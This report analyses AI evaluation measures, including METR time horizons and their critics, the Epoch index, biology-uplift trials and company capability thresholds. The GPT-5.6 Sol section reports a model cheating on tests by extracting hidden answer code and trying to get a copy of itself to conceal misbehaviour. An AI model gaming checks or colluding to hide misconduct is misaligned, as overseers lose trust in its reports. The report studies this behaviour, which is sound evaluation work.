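Investors who compare companies by their latest scores are using the least reliable part of the data. According to the note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. Metavert lists a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

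The horizon also omits cost, for which METR has since proposed a separate measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which AI and human labour buy the same improvement. AI is the better value only on smaller budgets. METR tested the measure on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and its estimates for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

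### The success rate depends on the decision

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The relevant figure depends on how easily someone can check the model's work and how serious a failure would be.

Suppose a programmer needs four hours for a task, and a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. If checking the result takes half an hour and the programmer redoes the failures, the task takes an average of 2.5 hours of human time (0.5 + 0.5 × 4). If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five hours, which is longer than the task takes without the model. At 80 per cent success, the same three-hour check would bring the average to 3.8 hours, saving only 12 minutes.

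Marcus makes the related objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that unreliability is generative AI's main problem and that a 50 per cent horizon does not address it. He is right about work that nobody checks. METR agrees in its note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more.

A lower success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be 97 per cent. But GPT-5's results suggest that repetition helps less than this. For example, if a model always completes a third of the tasks, never completes another third, and completes the rest half the time, five attempts per task raise its success rate only from 50 to 66 per cent.

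METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 per cent reliability. The note estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. With only 30 tasks, a model that fails one task in 100 would often look perfect, because it has a 74 per cent chance of completing them all. With 300 tasks, that chance falls to 5 per cent. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2 per cent of them were broken, no model could reach 99 per cent, and every model's horizon would come out as zero.

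Extending the existing curve is an unreliable way to estimate a 99 per cent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, it would give about 46 seconds on the current tasks and 7 seconds on the original ones, although the two 50 per cent horizons are almost the same. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. According to the note, improving on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

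### Software tasks and other work

The time horizon varies widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In a separate OpenAI benchmark of paid programming jobs, the model's success rate didn't correlate with the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and the note's author doesn't know why.

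Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score the results. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) uses email to show what such tasks leave out. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and models write fluent ones, yet people still write their own. A good reply may depend on information the model lacks, such as what was said in a corridor or whether the sender wants the job on offer.

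METR gives similar reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times know little about the task beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced employees. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR's results suggest this matters, because models did worse on its messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

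Another METR study shows that a model's time horizon can be a poor guide to productivity gains at work. The Star describes a randomised trial in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they were actually 19 per cent slower. In early 2026 METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20 per cent faster. Both results are compatible with the time horizon, because they concern developers working with AI, while the horizon measures a model working alone. For a decision about staffing, a trial with a company's own employees is much better evidence than the time horizon.

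### Whether the human times are accurate

The strongest outside criticism concerns METR's measurements of how long its tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR recruited too few people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and ended up with only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them by the hour, so slow work often paid better despite bonuses for speed. They also lacked the background a professional would have. On problems from METR's own software, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it hired.

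Witkin adds that around two-thirds of the task families he could identify in the main set were at risk of contamination, because the tasks or their solutions were public. He concludes that the chart cannot be fixed.

METR did not comment on the article before publication, but it answers some of the criticisms in its papers and notes. It acknowledges that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a freelancer new to the project. It also argues that the trend would hold despite large errors in these times. For example, if every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too. At seven months per doubling, correcting the error would delay any projected milestone by about two years without changing the doubling time.

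Witkin replies that the errors may differ between tasks, because expertise may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for ten-hour tasks. METR would measure 9.2 doublings from one minute to ten hours, but the true progress, from one minute to two hours, would be 6.9 doublings. If METR measured a doubling time of seven months, the true doubling time would be about nine months.

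The error Witkin describes could change the measured speed of the trend, but only a much larger error would make the trend disappear. According to the METR note, errors of this kind wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The note acknowledges that most of the longer tasks rely on estimates, and that a consistent error in those could distort how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin's criticism is therefore strongest against claims of recent acceleration and phrases such as "a task that takes humans five hours", and it gives much less reason to doubt that models improved greatly.

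### Month-long tasks and dates for AGI

When forecasters extend the trend to tasks that take months or years, small differences in the doubling time can shift the forecast dates a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.9 hours is about five doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Those doublings would take about three years at seven months each, but less than two years at the 131 days that METR (2026) estimated for models released since 2023.

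It isn't clear what a horizon of several months would mean, because all of METR's tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length involve working with others. One question in the note is whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who does the whole job independently. METR had no tasks in which a model works with a person over many exchanges, so this question couldn't be answered from its data.

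The growth rate may not stay constant. Marcus compares the extrapolations to predicting a baby's adult weight from the fact that its weight has just doubled. The opposite argument, which the note calls a good one, is that AGI could do tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. There is little data on how much faster. According to the note, changing this assumption alone in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

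Short-range forecasts have been difficult too. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but sees it as a sign that progress is faster than she expected.

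### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it would answer |
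|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | How long a task can the model complete within the rules? |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | How well does it do when it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported | How long a task can it pass by any means? |

An employer needs the first value, because a program that passes the tests only by cheating is useless to a customer. The second would interest researchers who want to measure skill separately from honesty, but discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

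A safety tester might prefer the third figure, since a model that exploits flaws in a test might also exploit flaws in its own restrictions. But a model that finds a bug in METR's software hasn't completed a 270-hour project, and 270 hours is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR therefore judged the danger from other evidence. OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors at software and research. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

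The cheating is evidence about risk, whatever its effect on the horizon. METR also learned of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, but warned that a later model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them. A single number for task length can't distinguish a model that has fewer problems from one that hides them.

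### Measurements after GPT-5.6 Sol

By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next large update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

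Models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to choosing a research direction than debugging is, so they are more relevant to whether AI can take over AI research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues the same month that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows far shorter horizons on real work. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. His evidence is a good reason not to apply METR's horizons to ordinary research work, but it doesn't show that METR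 measured its own tasks wrongly, because real tasks differ from METR's in so many ways.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same progress looks less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has risen in a nearly straight line, though faster since 2024, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted on a linear axis. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed many people who saw METR's chart, was not far above the trend on Epoch's index.

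The index estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A *link function* then converts the gap between them into an expected score:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A model two units above that difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the results of many models on many benchmarks.

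METR's curve is also logistic, but it uses the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step, much like a fixed number of points on Epoch's index. The table shows the difference this makes, using the rounded horizons in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Step | Time horizon | Increase in minutes | Increase in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
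| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 540 | 2.0 |

The last step added three times as many minutes to the time horizon as all the earlier steps combined, but it was the smallest step in doublings, though it also happened over a shorter period than any other step except the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

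### Whether capability has a unit

In August 2026, critics argued that neither picture is the true one, because capability has no natural unit and such measures can only rank models.

Epoch's index uses a logistic link function to relate a model's capability to its benchmark score. Suppose three models score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on a benchmark. On the logistic curve, each gap is about two units of capability. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the first gap would be almost four times the second. Both methods put the models in the same order, and a straight line with cut-off ends fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve. So the size of the gaps depends more on the modelling choice than on the data.

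Measuring in time may not avoid this problem, even though an hour is a real unit with a true zero. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder, so a task that takes twice as long may be only slightly more difficult. Taking the hours literally also leads to the odd conclusion that one version update was a greater advance than all the progress in AI before it, because Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6's is 7.1 hours longer.

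Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that doublings of task length are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

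Defenders of the measures reply that the measures agree with one another, and one paper reports a correlation of 0.85 between Epoch's index and the time horizon. This is good evidence that both measure something general, and it supports using them to rank models. But it doesn't solve the problem of units, because replacing every horizon with its logarithm would leave the ranking the same while turning a steeply accelerating curve into a nearly straight line.

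The missing unit matters for one of Anthropic's commitments. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. After examining this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress on Epoch's index was part of the evidence, and that Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

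Measuring "twice as fast" on the index requires a point to represent the same amount of progress now as it did two years ago. The index overstates the acceleration if recent points are easier to gain and understates it if they are harder. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed much of it from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the index. Anthropic could make the commitment easier to check by also naming research tasks that a model must not be able to do alone until the safeguards are ready. Testers would then not need to agree on a unit of progress to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

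## Biology tests and the danger of misuse

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon and therefore needs extra safeguards. These include software that blocks dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and stronger security against theft. Unnecessary safeguards waste money and get in the way of scientists who study diseases, but omitting necessary ones could lead to many deaths.

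Testers cannot measure this danger directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so they rely on evidence that is safer to collect. The table lists the main kinds, starting with the one furthest from actual harm.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | what a model knows about biology | whether anyone could use the knowledge |
| Expert troubleshooting tests | how well a model solves practical laboratory problems on paper | whether a user can recognise good advice and follow it |
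| Planning trials | whether people write better plans with a model's help | whether they could carry out the plans |
| Laboratory trials | whether people complete practical tasks with a model's help | obtaining materials, avoiding detection and wanting to cause harm |
| Risk estimates | the likelihood and severity of harm | nothing in principle, but they depend heavily on judgement |

### Expert troubleshooting tests

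The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 questions that don't need images, and reports that experts answered 21.1 per cent of these correctly.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But the experts' scores are so low that a model can beat them and still be unreliable. A model that got 42 per cent of the text questions right would score twice as high as the experts and still get more than half the questions wrong. A beginner probably wouldn't notice a wrong answer, though an experienced virologist might.

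The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more directly relevant to misuse because its questions are similar but cover pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. It still tests only written answers, so a high score can't show whether a person with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Beginners who can use AI do much better on written biology tests than beginners who only have the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether beginners with AI also do better at practical work. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

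1. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models.
2. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.
3. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but no written instructions and no help from staff.
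4. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome as the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

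Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would complete a task using only the internet, this estimate implies about 28 would complete it with AI. The interval runs from 15 to 52, so it includes both a slight disadvantage and a large benefit. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but other versions of the model gave similar overall results.

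### What the trial rules out

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners several times more successful at typical tasks of this kind within eight weeks. It also gives reason not to treat test scores as a measure of practical help. The AI group could use o3, which had outperformed most experts in written testing, but still rarely finished the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

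The result doesn't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The observed rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real ones. The success rates therefore overstate what a beginner could do alone. But the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, whereas an attacker might have years of it and could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not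 be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

The trial has also become part of a dispute about *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people usually gain from experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, well above what the researchers expected. But 144 of the 153 participants (94 per cent) failed to complete the core tasks. Inexperience held most of them back, but if enough beginners tried, many could still succeed at that failure rate.

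### Why the result may not apply to newer models

The beginners may have failed because they lacked hands-on skill or because the models gave them bad advice. Better models might change little if skill was the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle was bad advice, the result could become out of date as soon as the advice improved.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined a task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. A model could in principle make this choice for them, since it requires only a computer.

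The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task. This suggested that the other 44 had failed at the practical stage. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

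The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who avoided the mistakes may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the models' errors clearly explain part of the poor result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors and handle badly written questions better. This finding makes the trial less reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show how many more beginners would succeed with them.

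Newer systems also help in ways the trial did not test. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves. These agents also let experts try far more designs than before. A trial with beginners can't measure how much more an expert could achieve with their help.

Answering the question for current models would take another laboratory trial, preferably one that also included experienced people. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The more recent evidence comes mainly from written tests and planning exercises.

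### Planning trials at Anthropic

Anthropic has run both practical and written trials. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with basic biology procedures, in which the company found no evidence that access to its model Claude helped. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models without the usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than those who used only the internet. The later trial also used much better models, so the difference in results doesn't prove that AI helps only with written work.

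The system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 report on the model's tests, describes a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called the result its strongest evidence from any single test that the model could replace rare expertise.

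The result is weak evidence because there were only six teams. A random ranking would put generalists in the top two places one time in five. The result makes a very large advantage for specialists less likely, but they could still have a moderate one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team did the exercise without AI to test that estimate.

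### How OpenAI and Anthropic classify their models

Both companies use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, and both have applied safeguards before they had proof that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High at its launch in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner this much.

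Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons. It therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that includes automatic checks on requests and answers.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

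- **CB-1** covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2** covers models that can replace the rare human experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.

The table shows how the company applied them to three models in 2026.

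| Model | System card | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | treated as crossed | not crossed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | treated as crossed | not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | crossed | not crossed |

In June, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passed CB-1. Its test results were consistent with the model giving specific information that would save even experts substantial time, so the company applied the safeguards. Anthropic still used the phrase "treat the model as having" for Opus 5, which it released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. By September it used firmer wording for Mythos 5.1, stating its judgement that the model has CB-1 capabilities.

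The decision on CB-2 was harder. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from serious errors, but it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and might already replace top experts in a few areas. In September it again reached a negative judgement on CB-2, with some uncertainty.

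The company did not base its safeguards on the CB-2 classification alone. It released the general version of Mythos 5, called Claude Fable 5, with new software that restricts access to advanced biology research, and offered the full capabilities only to vetted users. This was sensible, because a model just below the threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it. A company that added safeguards only after a model had clearly crossed a threshold would ignore most of its test results.

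The safeguards also have limits that no capability test can reveal. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it. It didn't believe such attackers were prioritising this, and it judged the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons low, but higher than for any earlier model.

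### "We cannot rule it out" and "we have shown it"

Suppose a company's tests leave a 5 per cent chance that a model would give attackers serious help. The company has shown neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. It could release the model without safeguards under a rule that requires proof of danger, but not under one that requires proof of safety.

The better rule depends on the cost of each error. If safeguards would prevent all of the harm, they are worth adding when:

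p × H > C

If a model might give attackers serious help, the case for safeguards depends on how likely that is, how much harm to expect if it happens, and what the safeguards cost. If the expected harm would be 1,000 times the cost, safeguards that prevent all of it are worthwhile whenever the probability of serious help is above 0.1 per cent. If they would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 0.2 per cent. In either case, waiting for proof that the model gives such help would be a serious mistake.

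The trial by Hong and colleagues meets neither standard. It found no significant benefit from AI, so it didn't show that the models help beginners complete the core tasks. But its interval included more than a doubling of success on a typical task, so it didn't rule out a large benefit. A company that treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety is assuming, without saying so, that a model is safe until shown to be dangerous.

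No test can rule out harm completely, so a company that restricted models on any doubt would have to restrict every model. "We cannot rule it out" is a usable rule only if the company specifies how much doubt is enough. Precaution also gives a company less reason to pay for the trials that would settle whether a model is dangerous, because it can classify the model as dangerous without proof.

False alarms also matter because they block legitimate work. Anthropic admitted that it had designed the blocking software for Fable 5 to catch as much as possible so that it could launch the model sooner, and that it planned to make the software more precise later. In its apps, a blocked request goes to a less capable model. Better software and special access for vetted researchers make precautions less disruptive, so it is reasonable to take them at a lower probability of harm.

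Anthropic also appears to apply different standards to its two thresholds. It treated doubt about CB-1 as a reason to classify Mythos 5 as having crossed that threshold. It was also uncertain about CB-2, but followed its best judgement and classified the model as not having crossed. This may be justified, because the stricter safeguards for CB-2 would probably cost more. But CB-2 concerns worse potential harms, which is a reason to require less proof that a model has crossed it. The company could make the decision easier to assess by publishing the probability at which it would treat a model as having crossed each threshold.

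### Risk limits in aviation and the nuclear industry

A company that wants to name such a probability also needs to estimate the harm. This is one argument for basing decisions on estimated risk, as regulators in some other industries do.

The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have one about once a century. Koessler and colleagues also describe a British nuclear rule under which a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, regulators expect operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

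The British model would suit AI better than a single cutoff, because it has a middle range of risk in which a company has to keep improving its safeguards. A limit on risk also lets companies replace a safeguard with a cheaper one that works equally well. A rule that required particular safeguards for every CB-1 model could keep them in place long after better ones existed.

American nuclear regulators already use risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

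The main objection is still that nobody can estimate AI risk well enough. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very wide range instead of a clear line. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the estimate runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it can't show whether the model is within the limit.

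They recommend a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty. In this example, a cautious regulator would require safeguards because the upper end of the range is above the limit. They also want companies to compare a model's risk with a suitable base case, such as what the same person could do without the model. Their aim is "good, not perfect" thresholds. This approach is reasonable for decisions that companies have to make now, although a wide enough margin would again restrict almost every model.

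### Forecasts of a human-caused outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to connect the novice trial to an actual risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute questioned 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

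Before they knew the results, the participants predicted how many beginners would complete the core tasks. Most expected AI to help a good deal.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All participants (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results of the trial. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, although 30 of them didn't change their estimates.

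The institute then asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks and 5 per cent of the internet group did, the median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent. If 50 per cent of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

Estimates like these could help a regulator choose a capability threshold. Suppose the regulator decided that AI must not raise the yearly probability of such an outbreak by more than 0.2 percentage points. On the median forecast, a model that raised beginners' success from 5 to 25 per cent would raise that probability by about 0.4 points, about twice the limit. The regulator could then set the threshold at a smaller improvement in beginners' success, which testers can measure in a laboratory.

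The figures are much too uncertain to base a decision on alone. They cover accidents as well as attacks, and include outbreaks unrelated to AI. The median participant overestimated the AI group's success rate about fivefold, which is a reason to doubt the same people's estimates of an outbreak, which are harder to check. Their estimates were closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's forecasts, and people can come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

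Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. The median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasters may have overcorrected after their first forecasts proved too high. They made the new forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to errors that newer models no longer make, and AI models have improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected. A new trial could test the 2026 forecasts and would give companies a much better basis for deciding whether current models need safeguards against misuse by beginners.

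## What the cases have in common and how to choose a measure

Each of the eight cases involves using a measure suited to one question about AI to decide a different question. Not all of these uses are in force. The EU has not adopted the benchmark proposal, and using a scale of general intelligence to decide on safeguards is only a possibility.

| Measure | Question it was built for | Decision | Main error |
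|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much computation did the training take? | Which models have systemic-risk duties in the EU | Covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, which is at least as capable |
| Benchmark scores | Which models do better on a fixed set of tasks? | Which models the EU should classify as having systemic risk | Don't show whether a model would help an attacker |
| Company revenue | How much does a company sell? | Which American developers must assess catastrophic risk | Exempts a start-up with a dangerous model |
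| Total processing performance | How fast does a chip calculate? | Which chips need a licence for export to China | Passed the H20, which does some of the work of running models faster than the H100 |
| Scales of general intelligence | How does a system compare with people across many tasks? | Which models need safeguards | Would miss a mediocre model with one dangerous skill |
| Profit | How much does a company earn? | When OpenAI has built AGI | Changes with costs and prices even if the models stay the same |
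| Time horizon | How long are the tasks a model can complete alone? | Where to invest, and which jobs AI can do | Describes tidy software tasks, which most jobs don't resemble |
| Written biology tests | How well does a model answer questions about laboratory work? | Which models need safeguards against misuse | A model that beat most experts on paper did not get more beginners through the core laboratory tasks |

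### Five kinds of mismatch

Most of the cases involve more than one kind of error. The most common is to measure the wrong link in the chain from training compute to capability, risk and harm. For example, lawmakers measure compute when they want to prevent harm, and companies measure what a model knows when they are worried about attackers. Organisations deciding whether to use an AI system have a similar problem. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), managers have to justify these decisions, but most tests only measure what models can do and give little evidence of whether a system will be useful or will just move the burden to another part of the work.

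Measuring a link closer to harm helps, but the result is still an inference. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They show that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions, and want evaluators to state them.

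A measure can also describe the wrong unit, such as a company when the danger comes from a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes thresholds based on the developer (for example, its number of employees), the cost of development (including compute), the model (its test results) and the impact (the number of users). It recommends choosing the kind that fits the aim of the law. A revenue threshold makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, but a law meant to prevent misuse should use tests of the dangerous capability.

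The same document advises against using ordinary measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential model and a huge one may only be experimenting with AI. California nevertheless added its revenue threshold later that year. The American chip limits also had a unit problem, because they applied to individual chips while Chinese companies could rent thousands of them abroad.

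Sometimes a measure has the right link and unit but the wrong scale or success rate. METR's time horizon uses a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for work that nobody checks and perhaps too high for an attacker who can keep trying. GPT-5's total score for general intelligence doesn't show that it can't store memories.

Some measures come too late for the decisions they are meant to inform. Nobody can count a model's users before its release. *The California Report* gives the example of a developer that can hardly follow rules about training data because it learns only after release that they applied to its model. Other measures are available in time but go out of date. The OECD's ratings predate all of today's leading models, and the laboratory trial with beginners tested models from mid-2025.

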